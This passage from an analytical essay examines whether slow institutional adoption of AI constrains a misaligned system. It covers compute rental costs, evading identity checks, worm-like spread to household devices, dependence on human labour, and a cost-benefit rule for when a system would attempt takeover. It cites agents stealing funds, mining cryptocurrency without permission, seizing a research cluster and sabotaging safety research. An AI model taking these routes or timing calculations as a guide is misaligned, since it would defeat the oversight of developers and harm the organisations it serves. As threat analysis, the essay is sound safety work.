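| One copy of Qwen3.5-122B | 2 H100s | $3,650–$5,840 |
| One copy of GLM-5.2 | at least 16 H100s | from $29,200–$46,720 |
| 100 servers with the older chip | 800 A100s | $0.58–1.17 million |
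| 100 servers with the newer chip | 800 H100s | $1.46–2.34 million |

A small model can therefore stay in operation cheaply, but operating on the scale of a company is expensive. One copy can usually serve several agents at once, so a modest budget would support more agents than the table suggests. But the most capable models may need more hardware per copy than any model in the table, and a system that moved to a smaller model to save money would lose some of the ability that made it dangerous.

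### Earning or stealing the rent

Stein cites cases in which criminals manipulated AI agents into transferring cryptocurrency worth hundreds of thousands of dollars. A theft of $300,000 would pay for 100 H100 servers for four to six days, or for running one copy of Qwen3.6-27B for at least 17 years.

Lawful work might not cover even the smaller bill, the $1 to $2 an hour that a copy on one A100 has to earn day and night. If the model is public, its customers could rent the same chip and run it themselves, so competition would tend to push the price of its work down towards the cost of running it. The system would need something that other sellers of the same model lacked, such as better tools, an established reputation or a willingness to commit fraud. In Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns*, Anthropic's researchers give an imagined example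 of fraud, "a model that scams people for compute credits".

An AI can also use computing power to make money. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* reports that an experimental agent from researchers linked to Alibaba mined cryptocurrency without permission. Mining needs no customer or employer, and it works much better when somebody else pays for the machine. It can't dependably pay for rented chips, because if it could, people would rent chips to mine until the profit disappeared.

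When an agent has delegated access, somebody else often pays for its computing power. The invoice agent that could send out £1 million a day could redirect enough in about two days to rent the 100 servers for a month. The agent that runs a web shop's cloud account wouldn't need to move any money, since it could rent an extra machine and the shop would get the bill. A finance director would notice a bill for 800 chips, but an extra $730 a month might go unnoticed for a long time at a company that already spends heavily on computing. Slow integration helps directly here, because an agent that nobody has connected to a bank or a cloud account has to find money and an identity some other way.

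### A name on the account

A cloud provider or bank can check a customer's identity before supplying anything. An AI system has no passport or registered company of its own, so these checks work against it even if nobody recognises it as an AI. It would have to use a stolen or invented identity, or persuade a person to open the account. AISI's tests included simplified identity checks. Palisade's researchers arranged their four machines themselves, so the chain across three continents doesn't show that a model could have got past a provider's checks.

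They rented those machines from HyperStack, Spheron and JarvisLabs, none of which is a giant cloud provider. One or two chips are evidently available from many sellers, so a system that a careful company turned away could try another. The large providers are better placed to stop a system that wants thousands of chips, because fewer sellers can supply them and an unknown customer ordering that many would attract attention. If only the large providers checked identities, they would limit how large a misaligned system could grow but would not prevent it from surviving.

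Payment systems built for agents could weaken this barrier. Someone who gives an agent an account that it can spend from without approval provides both the money and the name on the account. Public payment tools for agents have multiplied, and direct cryptocurrency payments can be hard to reverse. If computing providers accepted such payments without asking who was responsible for an agent, the agent could buy computing power with stolen money without involving a person at any point.

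Payment accounts designed for agents could be safer than giving an agent a company card, as many firms would otherwise do. Such an account could have a named owner, a total spending limit and a list of permitted sellers, and the payment company could freeze it without disrupting the rest of the business. Regulators have started to look at agents' payments. Stein's method for tracking transaction tools was part of a trial with the UK's financial authorities, though it covers what developers publish and not who owns the accounts.

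### Machines that nobody rents

A system that takes over machines avoids these checks. In an experiment described on the research site CleverHans, a test worm (a program that copies itself from computer to computer) ran its language model on the machines it had captured, so its computing power was free. Servers with powerful chips are a small share of the machines on the internet, but Zhou and Freeman (2026), who work for Anthropic, argue in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that cheap household devices might be enough. They estimate that small models could be capable of the whole process by the end of 2026 if the models keep improving at their past rate.

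Zhou and Freeman got a 26-billion-parameter model running across 15 Android TV boxes that cost about $55 each. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, or about 34,000 a day. That is very slow for an agent that has to read files, plan and correct its mistakes, and they expect such a system to take days to double in size. They also had a 9-billion-parameter model set up working copies on eight of nine types of hardware.

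In the experiment on spreading, by contrast, GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server and installed a much smaller model on each machine it reached. It spread across all eight machines of a simplified test network in four of five trials, and reached seven in the other. Tom's Hardware points out that models small enough to fit on cheap devices can't yet finish the sequence reliably. The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) notes that Anthropic also didn't demonstrate replication through commercial data centres.

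Outside experts disagreed more about the size of the threat than about whether it would arrive. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, found "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration" in the work, according to Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026). In Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp evaluates AI models, said he had not expected to be really worried until the summer of 2027. Michael Bailey of Georgia Tech, who has studied internet worms since the early 2000s and, more recently, networks of hijacked devices, objected that the way the system entered the test machines was trivial and that it didn't copy itself in full. He expects a real version to put a small program on each device and send it instructions from elsewhere. If he is right,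 defenders could look for a central source of instructions, which Zhou and Freeman say their kind of replicator would lack.

Such a system's survival depends on whether it spreads faster than people remove it. If each copy tries n times to copy itself to other machines before someone shuts it down, and each attempt succeeds with probability p, it leaves np new copies on average. The population grows only if np is greater than 1. At the one-in-three success rate of Qwen3.6-27B in Palisade's tests, the population would grow if each copy made more than three attempts.

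Air and colleagues found that each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, and they cite a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intrusion. At one attempt an hour, a copy could make 240 attempts in 10 days, so the population could keep growing if just over 0.4 per cent of attempts succeeded. This calculation probably overstates the danger for servers, because there may not be 240 suitable targets within reach, and a transfer of 119 gigabytes followed by heavy use of the chips is easier to notice than an ordinary break-in. Household devices are easier to find, and few people monitor them. Kimwolf, a network of hijacked devices that operated in 2025 without any AI of this kind, included more than 1.8 million Android devices, according to Cybernews.

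Slow adoption of AI by companies doesn't protect a TV box that is already online with a weak password. Anthropic suggests that internet providers warn customers whose devices are infected and restrict them to a short list of safe sites, which would lower n. Providers did this with great success against Mirai, a network of hijacked devices that disrupted much of the internet in 2016. The UK's ban on easily guessed default passwords lowers p, at least for new devices.

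## Dependence on human labour and physical infrastructure

An AI system running on a network of hijacked TV boxes would not pay rent for computers, but it would still need electricity that people generate and cables that people repair. Every AI system operating today relies on people in this way. How much this limits a misaligned system depends on what it would have to do to reach its goal.

### Harm, control and survival

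Discussions of AI catastrophe often conflate three outcomes. A system might cause great harm, such as many deaths or billions of dollars of damage. It might hold power over people whose labour keeps its power stations and chip plants running. Or it might survive without any people.

Causing great harm requires the least physical integration. The invoice agent could seriously damage a company through one bank connection, and a country whose grid operators have never used AI still runs its grid with computers, which an AI might attack. Carl Shulman told Patel that in the early stages of a takeover, an AI would favour actions that depend more on knowledge than on large amounts of equipment. He thinks biological weapons are an example, because they need less industrial infrastructure than other weapons of mass destruction, although somebody would still have to do the laboratory work.

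An AI would need very few robots to hold power over working people if they obeyed it. Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, considers it plausible that AI systems could control the world while still depending on people for important physical tasks. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, who debated her in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, agrees that this is possible in theory. He imagines one AI model making every high-level decision and directing people through cameras and earpieces that they wear. He hopes people wouldn't put up with this, but expects it to become technically possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people do at a reasonable cost.

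To rule people this way, a system would have to give orders, check whether people followed them, and reward or punish them. Billions of people already carry some of the necessary equipment, a phone with a camera and a microphone. But a workforce that already takes daily instructions from AI would be easier to control than one with human managers, so slow adoption of AI in management would help constrain a misaligned system even if robots hardly mattered.

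Survival without people is the hardest of these outcomes, because machines would have to do every physical job that the system depends on. Integration is part of this outcome by definition, rather than only helpful to the system.

### What self-sufficient AI would have to do

Cotra calls a population of AI systems self-sufficient if it could keep copying itself indefinitely after all humans had died. The definition includes the chips, the industry that makes and powers them, and the robots that maintain that industry.

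Such a population would first have to repair and eventually replace its power plants, buildings and computers. It would also have to grow. At first it might need only software improvements, making its models smaller or more efficient so that more copies fit on the same chips. Once those gains ran out, it would need to mine high-purity quartz, make silicon wafers from it, etch the wafers into chips, construct buildings for them and find new sources of power. Over the long run it would have to replace materials as they ran short and protect itself from dangers such as geomagnetic storms.

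A model could have all the necessary skills and still not be self-sufficient. If people still built and maintained the power plants by hand and then all died, AI systems might not be able to deploy robots quickly enough to save the grid, though Cotra adds that they might find some creative solution. She doubts that this gap between what AI can do and what it is used for would last more than a couple of years, because AI companies and chip makers would race to automate their own work and could buy up slower suppliers. Her argument seems more convincing for chip designers, who already use a lot of software, than for electricity companies, which are heavily regulated and own equipment that lasts for decades.

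A later post on Planned Obsolescence tests how close a sector is to doing without people by asking how much output would fall if everyone stopped working. In every major sector today, it would fall by 100 per cent. Farm machinery has multiplied harvests, but no field would be sown if everyone stopped farming. Cotra uses "adequacy" for the point at which machines alone could produce anything at all, however badly. She thinks AI research is close to adequacy and wouldn't be totally shocked if it had already got there. She expects the production of AI, from power plants to chip factories, to reach adequacy later, after AI research has produced systems that learn physical skills quickly.

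### Replacing one failed server

When a server in a data centre breaks, software can detect the fault and move the work to another machine without human help, but a technician has to replace the faulty part. Other people assembled and delivered the spare, and its chips came from a plant that depends on thousands of specialists. The table lists the steps in this supply chain, back to the mine. The last column gives rough guesses at how long the data centre could keep running if everyone at that step stopped work at once.

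| Part of the chain | What people do there today | Time before the loss stops the data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Run power stations, deliver fuel, repair lines | Hours to weeks |
| Cooling and the building | Fix pumps, filters and leaks | Weeks to months |
| Network | Replace damaged fibre on poles and in crawl spaces | Months, for outside connections |
| The rack | Find and swap failed parts | Years, as machines fail one by one |
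| Delivery and assembly | Load ships, drive vans, build servers | Years, once spares run out |
| Chip plants | Adjust and repair specialised machines | Years |
| Mines and wafers | Dig, refine and transport materials | Years |

Electricity is a more urgent problem than broken servers, which would accumulate slowly. If 5 per cent of servers failed each year and nobody replaced any, just over half would still work after 13 years. A small system with its own solar panels, batteries and a few spare parts might therefore run unattended for a long time, but it couldn't grow, so it wouldn't be self-sufficient in Cotra's sense.

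Losing the later parts of the chain would take longer to have an effect, but those parts are very hard to replace. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the plants, because so much of the knowledge, such as which settings a particular machine needs, is in workers' heads. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the most advanced chips, had more than 70,000 employees in 2023, according to Shulman's interview with Patel, *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*.

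An AI system would also need workers in particular places. Lee points out that if a material comes from a mine in Chile, someone has to be at that mine, so an AI system couldn't gather all the workers it needed in one region. Cotra guesses that the current AI population needs tens of millions of people. Lee doesn't dispute this, but nobody seems to have counted them.

### How many robots there are

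According to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, the number of industrial robots in operation rose by 9 per cent in 2025, to 5 million. Factories installed more than 600,000 that year, 59 per cent of them in China. The federation forecasts 655,000 installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029. At 9 per cent a year, the number in operation would double about every eight years.

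These figures give the number of robots but not who could control them. Many industrial robots are arms that are fixed to a factory floor, repeat one job, and rely on people to bring parts and clear jams. An AI system that took over a car plant would have many of these arms but no robot that could go outside to fix a power line.

Humanoid robots could in principle do that, but there are few of them. In her debate with Lee, Cotra put output at thousands or tens of thousands of units and accepted that they weren't very useful yet. The next table starts from 10,000 in the first year and does not account for robots wearing out.

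| Growth in yearly output | Humanoids built in 10 years | Year in which the total passes 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.1 million | 22nd |
| 100% | 10.2 million | 14th |
| 200% | 295 million | 10th |

A robot that never stopped would work 168 hours a week, so 10 million of them could work as many hours as 42 million people on a 40-hour week. If Cotra is right that tens of millions of workers would be needed, robot production that doubled every year for a decade might be just about enough. But the robots would have to be durable and as capable as people from the start.

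Shulman argues that growth could be much faster than this. The car industry makes over 60 million vehicles a year, which at about 1.5 tonnes each is 90 million tonnes of machinery, or the weight of a billion 90-kilogram robots. If factories switched from cars to robots, as American factories switched to weapons in the Second World War, and very capable AI directed the work, he expects that the number of robots could double in less than a year at first and in a few months later on. People would do the tasks robots couldn't yet do. An unskilled worker with a phone and a headset could follow instructions from an AI, which could do the looking and deciding that take up much of workers' time even in an advanced factory.

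Comparing cars and robots by weight makes robots look easier to produce than they are, though, because robots need hands and cars don't. Shulman says hands are probably the scarcest component. His estimate also assumes AI far more capable than today's, and people willing to rebuild a large part of the world economy around it.

### When self-sufficient AI might arrive

Cotra wrote in January 2026 that a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and more likely than not would exist within ten. Lee gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within 20 years. His median is 50 years, and he puts the chance that it never happens at 10 to 20 per cent.

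Lee and Cotra disagree mostly about robots. Lee has said he wouldn't be surprised if AI had the necessary mental abilities within ten years, but he doesn't think it would have enough robots to use them. Cotra thinks today's humanoids are useless mainly because their software is poor. If she is right, better AI would make existing designs useful, and manufacturers could start expanding output straight away. Lee thinks the hardware is also far behind the human body. A human hand has many touch sensors and can pick something up without crushing it, and a body can work for decades with modest upkeep. A prototype that costs a million dollars, runs for an hour or two and needs repair after a few days can't replace a human worker, however good its software.

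Lee also draws on his reporting, six years before the debate, on Starship, a company whose small wheeled robots delivered lunches on a university campus. The robots worked well, and he thought they would soon be everywhere. Starship has grown a lot since then, but they still aren't, and he suspects that reliability, maintenance and thin profits are part of the reason. Waymo's self-driving cars took far longer than expected to go from handling 99 per cent of situations to handling nearly all of them. Once someone builds a prototype humanoid with every ability a person has, Lee expects it to take another 10 to 20 years to produce 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable robots.

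Lee's examples are good evidence about products that have to make money one city at a time, but weaker evidence about chip production, where demand is very strong. Cotra argues that TSMC isn't expanding fast enough for the AI companies, which will pay well for anything that helps. Lee agrees that more chip plants would be profitable but doubts that robots would provide them, because most routine work in the plants is probably automated already and expertise may be what is scarce. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on that expertise because it is valuable, and that systems with more general intelligence could work out the rest from textbooks and trial and error. Her ten-year figure depends on both of these claims, and on companies automating physical work at the same time as software.

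The last few per cent of the work may matter more than the rest in determining how long AI depends on people. Lee expects companies to keep buying cheap specialised machines that do 95 to 99 per cent of a job and to pay a person to do what remains. This makes business sense and would keep people indispensable for a long time. Cotra thinks that general-purpose robots will eventually do the remaining tasks, much as language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing at around the same time. She also thinks it possible that very advanced AI could do without humanoids by developing tiny, partly biological machines that reproduce themselves. Lee thinks that could take decades too.

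Lee and Cotra mostly agree on what to watch. Both would track how many humanoid robots there are and how well they work. Lee would pay particular attention to price and ease of repair, and would take fast progress in robotics with few humanoids as a sign that people will remain essential. Cotra would also count specialised machines. She wants someone to map the whole supply chain behind AI, recording what people and robots do at TSMC and in power production, and then update the map as jobs disappear. If general-purpose robotics stagnated over the next couple of years, she would expect the robot route to take longer.

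### Why digital control would come first

Shulman's takeover scenario begins with computers because, he argues, an AI could command robots against people only if its developers had already lost the power to correct it. Otherwise they would have trained that behaviour out. The programs that developers use to retrain a model, inspect its workings or block its actions all run on computers, so a system that took over those computers could change what its developers saw. They would get good reports and keep supplying it with electricity, chips and eventually robots.

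In July, OpenAI's agents partly reached this kind of position when they took over one of the company's research clusters, but the company's monitoring still raised an alert. For Shulman's account to hold, a system would have to be able to defeat the monitoring and keep it defeated.

Shulman notes that people could physically destroy a misaligned AI's servers until it either controlled society or had infrastructure that didn't depend on people. Giant data centres are limited in number and easy to find, so he thinks the AI would have good reason to stay inconspicuous and let people go on building. On this account, factories full of robots under AI control would be a late sign of trouble. Slow physical integration would give people more time to shut the AI down, but they would have to know that they needed to.

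### Dependence as a deterrent

A system that needs people has a reason not to destroy them. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, makes a related argument and concludes that human extinction would be hard to bring about. According to The Sociable's summary of the RAND study behind the article, an AI would need the goal of causing extinction, access to important physical systems, the ability to operate without human maintainers, and the ability to deceive or persuade people. ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist* reports that Vermeer thinks the attempt would fail if any of these were missing.

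That argument concerns extinction and is much less reassuring about loss of control, since a misaligned system that depended on human labour could keep people working. The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies to Vermeer that a system which had already taken control could take as long as it liked over the rest. In Shulman's view, a government that believed a system could kill most of its citizens might let it build independent infrastructure and hope it kept its word, because the alternative would be immediate disaster.

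If a misaligned AI still needed human workers, they would have some power over it because they could refuse to work. How much would depend on how many of them it needed. Tens of millions of workers in many countries would be hard to watch and replace, and a strike at a few power stations might do real damage. Cotra points out that if the number fell to thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced people or willing helpers could be enough. The deterrent would therefore weaken well before AI became fully self-sufficient, so a forecast of when AI will no longer need any workers would date that weakening too late.

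A system might also act before it has built the infrastructure it needs. Shulman describes a "seed", a compact set of flexible manufacturing equipment from which AI could regrow an industrial base after a war or pandemic. The seed would only have to make parts faster than they wore out, not match today's supply chains. A system with a few seeds in remote places would have little to fear from mutual destruction. Shulman calls this a very extreme technological demand, and nothing in the robot figures suggests that it is close. Without a seed, the system would have to build robots and power plants while the grid was failing.

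The deterrent also assumes that the system wants to keep running. Shulman thinks a system's goals may give little weight to the survival of any one copy, because developers create and delete copies of a model all the time. The system might still want some copy to survive if its goal was something that had to be maintained, but not all goals are like that. An invoice agent that wanted only to have no supplier complaints would be satisfied by a world without suppliers, even if no copy of the agent survived.

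Even a system that wanted to survive could misjudge whether it still needed people. Cotra expects a period when nobody will be sure whether AI is self-sufficient, because robots will do most of the work and it won't be clear how replaceable the remaining people are. An AI system would face the same uncertainty about chip plants and power grids that had never run unattended. If it wrongly concluded that it could manage alone, its dependence on people wouldn't restrain it, and it would discover the mistake only after the harm was done.

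## When a system with little access would act and when it would wait

A misaligned AI that knows it still needs human workers has a reason to leave them alone. A system with little access has a more general reason to behave, because an attempt to get more access would probably fail. Limited access can therefore change what a system chooses to do as well as what it can do. It might leave the system with nothing worth trying, or push it to act while it is still weak.

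### What makes seeking power rational

Like Thorstad, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks the usefulness of power doesn't show that AI systems will seek it. In the second essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* (2025), he says his earlier work was too vague on this point and sets out the conditions on agency, goals and incentives that a system must meet before it would seek power.

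The system must be able to make and compare plans, and it must act on the one it picks without dropping it halfway. Some of the plans it considers must involve going rogue, Carlsmith's term for seeking power in ways people didn't intend. A chatbot that writes a good business plan on request has some ability to plan, but its own behaviour may not follow from any plan.

A system would seek power only if it cares at least partly about outcomes in the world, and over a long enough period to get the power and use it. A coding agent with ten minutes to finish a task might benefit from hacking into extra computers, but it wouldn't have time. Carlsmith doubts that companies have much reason to build systems that care about the unlimited future, though a job such as helping a company grow over five years needs a fairly long view. Companies are unlikely to give that job to an agent they have barely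 connected to anything, so slow integration may also limit the number of agents with long-term goals. It wouldn't eliminate them, because training can produce long-term goals that nobody planned.

Finally, the system has to prefer its best rogue option to its best alternative. Carlsmith imagines an employee who is thinking of hacking into her company's payment system. She thinks she has a 50% chance of getting away with it, and success would bring her about $10 million and a life on the run. Her decision depends on how much she wants the money on those terms (ambition), how much she minds lying and stealing (inhibition), how much she fears getting caught (failure aversion) and how content she is in her job (satisfaction). Her employer can make the theft harder, which Carlsmith calls option control, or hire people who wouldn't want to steal, which he calls motivation control. He notes that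 societies use both against crime. Limiting an AI system's access is a form of option control.

### A rule for acting

A short formula can combine these factors. Let p be the system's estimate of its chance of success, and S the value it places on success, allowing for anything it dislikes about the way there. F is the value of trying and failing, and C is the value of continuing to cooperate. The system acts if

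p × S + (1 − p) × F > C.

Solving for p gives a threshold of (C − F) / (S − F). If S is 100, F is 0 and C is 20, the system acts when it thinks its chance of success is above 0.20. The table uses invented values to show how the threshold moves.

| What changes | S | F | C | Acts if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 100 | 0 | 20 | 0.20 |
| Failure has worse consequences | 100 | −50 | 20 | 0.47 |
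| Cooperation pays better | 100 | 0 | 40 | 0.40 |
| It dislikes what it would have to do | 50 | 0 | 20 | 0.40 |
| Failure costs it almost nothing | 100 | 15 | 20 | 0.06 |

Limited access mainly lowers p, which by itself deters large gambles better than small probes. The last row shows where lowering p stops helping. An invoice agent that tries to open a payroll folder and gets an error message has lost nothing, so it might as well try even when the odds are poor. If someone investigates such errors and switches the agent off, the same poor odds may be enough to deter it.

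Limited access may also lower C, because an agent that can do little may achieve little by cooperating. When F is 0, the threshold is C divided by S, so a restriction that halves both p and C leaves the decision unchanged. Restrictions deter most when they remove what a system would need to gain further access but leave what it needs for its ordinary work, which is another argument for least privilege.

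Classic arguments for expecting an AI takeover don't need most of these details. As Carlsmith points out, they assume a system that could take over very easily and in many ways. Its p is therefore close to 1, so it can ignore how bad failure would be, and it can probably find a route that avoids whatever it dislikes doing. At p = 0.99, S only has to exceed 20.2 for the system to act. Carlsmith finds such an advantage disturbingly plausible if AI improves very fast, but he thinks people may be able to avoid it, partly because many other AI systems would exist by then. Slow integration affects the system's choice only if it keeps p well below 1.

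The odds of success also depend on what the system wants. *Scheming AIs* (2023), an earlier report by Carlsmith, notes that escape could be easy while takeover is difficult. A system that wanted only to copy itself out of its developer's computers might have good odds even in a world that had barely integrated AI. Poor odds could also discourage a system that wanted more than escape from behaving deceptively during training, since the opportunity it was waiting for might come to nothing.

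### Waiting for better odds

The rule so far compares acting now with cooperating for good. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, derives a similar comparison over time. In his model, a system gets one unit of value for each period it runs, and people may shut it down in any period. If it confronts them, it takes a one-time loss of value, and they can no longer shut it down. If the chance of a shutdown is 1 per cent per period and the system values each period 1 per cent less than the one before, cooperating is worth about 50 units and confrontation is worth 99 units minus the loss. The system should therefore confront people if the loss is less than about 49 units.

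Saklakov assumes that confrontation always succeeds, but the chance of success is the main thing limited access would change. If a failed attempt is worth nothing, the system would need about a 51 per cent chance of success even if the attempt had no other downside. Conditions in the model also never change, so the system would act either immediately or never. If confrontation is worthwhile at all, delay only adds risk.

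Waiting makes sense only if the odds will improve, and integration is one thing that could improve them. Suppose, with the same starting values, that p is 0.25 now and will be 0.50 once institutions have given the system more access. Suppose also that there is a 0.3 probability that the developer replaces the system first, an outcome worth 0 to it. Acting now is worth 0.25 × 100 = 25, while waiting is worth 0.7 × 0.50 × 100 = 35, so the system waits. If integration is slow and p will rise only to 0.30, waiting is worth 0.7 × 0.30 × 100 = 21, so the system acts now. Waiting is the better choice only if p will rise above 0.25 / 0.7, or about 0.36.

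| Pace of integration | p now | p later | Act now | Wait | Cooperate | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.25 | 0.50 | 25 | 35 | 20 | Wait |
| Slows down from now on | 0.25 | 0.30 | 25 | 21 | 20 | Act now |
| Slow all along | 0.15 | 0.20 | 15 | 14 | 20 | Cooperate |

In the last row, slow integration has kept the system's current odds of success low, so the motive to act disappears. In the middle row, the slowdown begins after the system has gained a fair amount of access, which gives it a reason to use that access before its prospects get worse. Slow integration is therefore safest when it starts early, and a sudden slowdown could provoke the attempt it was meant to prevent.

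Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research discussed whether AI systems would act early or wait in a July 2025 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested that they would wait because they would come to make up a larger share of the economy and have more physical power, but might act early because developers could replace them with models that had other goals. Greenblatt added that they might also act early because they expected people to get better at controlling them, or because they were impatient. He thinks the most plausible way for AI to take over may be that people give the systems everything they need. The systems would do useful work for years while secretly distorting the results of safety research, and would act only when people were in their way. Slow integration would do the most against this plan, which depends entirely on delegated access.

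The pace of integration probably affects a particular model's odds of success more than its successors' odds. After training ends, a model's odds improve mainly through changes in its surroundings, such as new permissions, better tools or more copies. Later models will usually be more capable, so their odds could be higher even if integration did not increase.

The example also assumes that the system places no value on what its successor does. If the successor's existence were worth 30 to it, because the two had partly similar goals, waiting in the middle row would be worth 21 + 0.3 × 30 = 30, and the system would wait. Any value above about 13 would be enough. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* suggests that developers could deliberately change major parts of training, such as the data, between one model and the next, so that misaligned generations are less likely to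 share a goal. In this example, that would favour acting early over waiting.

### Early attempts as warnings

An early attempt is bad, but it has some advantages. In the example, when integration is fast, the developer replaces the system before it acts in 30 per cent of cases, and the system later tries and succeeds in 35 per cent and tries and fails in 35 per cent. When integration slows down, the system acts at once, succeeding in 25 per cent of cases and failing in 75 per cent. The slowdown makes success less likely and more than doubles the chance of a failure that people can learn from.

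Greenblatt hopes to put AI systems in this position, where they must either make aggressive moves early or keep doing useful work while people improve their defences. If people caught an early attempt, they could study it, test their safeguards against it and use it to convince others of the danger. He warns that AI could instead improve faster than the safeguards, so that a system's odds would get better the longer it waited.

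A failed attempt works as a warning only if someone notices it and responds, and the Medicare intrusion went unnoticed for weeks. Early attempts could also do serious harm even if they failed.

A system with very poor odds would give no such warning, because it wouldn't try. Redwood Research describes an imaginary model called CoCo-Q, working at an AI company in March 2028. It is misaligned and finds several security flaws in its data centre, but none offers a good enough chance of success to justify the risk of getting caught. It does its work, quietly sabotages some safety research, and never tries to take over. Its developer never discovers the misalignment, and in December deploys a more capable misaligned successor, which takes over. Deterring CoCo-Q was still good, but its apparent good behaviour helped the developer trust the next model.

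Redwood Research proposes raising the value of cooperating openly. It calls a system early if the system has no more than about a 1 per cent chance of gaining significant control over the future, far below the 0.20 threshold. The developer could offer such a system a donation to a foundation that would serve its interests, in return for revealing its misalignment and helping to make later models safe. The system would have to believe the offer. If the donation was worth 30 to the system but it thought the developer had only a 50 per cent chance of keeping its promise, the offer would be worth 15, less than the 20 it would get by staying hidden. At 80 per cent the offer would be worth 24.

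Scott Alexander discussed a similar amnesty for misaligned models on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He thought it would not work on a single system that could take over the world, since no pension would be worth as much to it. But he thought it might work on early systems that could expect little better than serving people under close scrutiny. Daniel Kokotajlo, now at the AI Futures Project, was more worried about whether people would keep the agreement than about whether the AI systems would.

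### Whether AI systems choose this way

Current models may not weigh their options this way. Carlsmith thinks existing agents can plan, act on their plans and pursue outcomes, at least weakly. He finds it harder to tell whether they consider rogue plans or care about outcomes far enough in the future.

Models can make roughly consistent bets when someone sets out the terms. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, offered models a series of nine programming contracts. A model that accepted a contract earned $1 if it succeeded and lost $1 if it failed, and it had an even chance of being able to do each task. Given the models' own estimates of their odds, their decisions were consistent with maximising expected utility, which is the kind of weighing the rule assumes. However, the models had to give an estimate before each decision and were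 told the payoffs, so the result doesn't show that a model would do the same calculation unprompted or apply it to breaking rules.

Jannes Elstner and co-authors tested the question more directly by placing agents in four realistic scenarios where they could protect themselves, acquire resources or guard their goals. The agents often schemed when given instructions written to provoke it, but rarely when given instructions taken from real products. The incentives in the scenario made a large difference, which fits the rule. But the stakes and the agent's influence over the outcome mattered more than oversight did, even though a system weighing its chances carefully should respond strongly to the risk of getting caught.

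The agents that attacked Hugging Face don't fit the rule neatly either, because METR thinks they could have cheated on their test without attacking anyone.

A system that does weigh its options may still misjudge its chances. Every model that Barkan and colleagues tested was overconfident, and newer models still are. *Blind Spots* (2026), an October study of command-line work, asked models to predict their success before they started. GLM-5.2 was the least overconfident, overestimating its success rate by 13 percentage points on one set of tasks and 15 on a harder one. The small model Qwen3.5-9B was the most overconfident, overestimating its rate by 38 and 41 points.

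An error of that size could easily change a decision. With the starting values, a system whose true chance was 0.10 should cooperate, but if it overestimated that chance by 13 points, to 0.23, it would act. Nine in ten such attempts would fail and give people more warnings, but one in ten would succeed, and a system that judged its abilities better would not have made the attempt. Some models in the contract experiment, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, learned from their failures to accept fewer contracts, while GPT-4.1 hardly changed. A system that people switched off after one failed attempt couldn't learn this way.

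Barkan and colleagues think overconfidence currently limits the risk from several kinds of misalignment, but warn that models could quickly get better at judging their own abilities. Such models would also be better at waiting, so early failures may become rarer as AI improves. People could then mistake the lack of incidents for evidence of better alignment.

### Many systems at once

The rule treats each system as deciding alone, but a company may run thousands of copies of one model. Suppose 100 copies each have a 1 per cent chance of success and their attempts are independent. A copy deciding alone would do better to cooperate. But the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent, so if every copy valued any copy's success as its own, they would all have reason to try.

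This calculation assumes that one copy's failure doesn't affect the rest. If the copies tried one after another, and the operators had a one-in-five chance of noticing each failure and shutting down every copy, the chance of success would fall to about 5 per cent, well below the threshold. By noticing failures quickly and treating one copy's failure as evidence about all of them, operators can therefore restore much of the deterrent that large numbers of copies remove.

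Carlsmith distinguishes systems that coordinate from systems that go rogue independently. Copies of one model are more likely to share long-term goals, though he notes that each copy might want power only for itself. Systems with different goals would have to divide whatever they won, which lowers S for each. They would also need a way to agree on a plan and a reason not to make a deal with people instead. If systems went rogue separately, people would have time to deal with one before the next, unless the attempts came close together.

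But coordination doesn't seem to require a long-term plan, as the Hugging Face attack showed. To deter a group like that with poor odds, an operator would have to keep the whole group's chances of success low, as well as each agent's.

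## Whether AI can still be withdrawn once institutions depend on it

An operator can deter misaligned copies of a model only if it is ready to shut them all down. Slow integration limits what a system can reach, and it also makes shutdown easier, because an organisation that hardly uses AI can switch it off and carry on. A company that connected its invoice agent last month could disconnect it today, and its clerks would go back to comparing invoices with orders by hand. After ten years, the company could still disconnect the agent, but it might have nobody left who could do the work.

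### How a company loses its fallback

Suppose the company starts with ten clerks who can reconcile invoices, a fifth of those remaining leave each year, and it stops replacing them once the agent works well. About five clerks remain after three years, and about three after five years. If paying suppliers on time takes four people, the company loses its fallback during the fifth year, without anyone having decided to give it up. The remaining clerks will also be out of practice, and the written procedures will describe forms and software the company no longer uses.

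Skills can start to disappear before AI does any of the work. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe "anticipatory disinvestment", in which firms and individuals stop investing in skills they expect AI to replace. School leavers who expect software to do bookkeeping will train for something else, so a company that wants to go back to human clerks may find few to hire. This is an argument from incentives, and it doesn't show how fast skills disappear.

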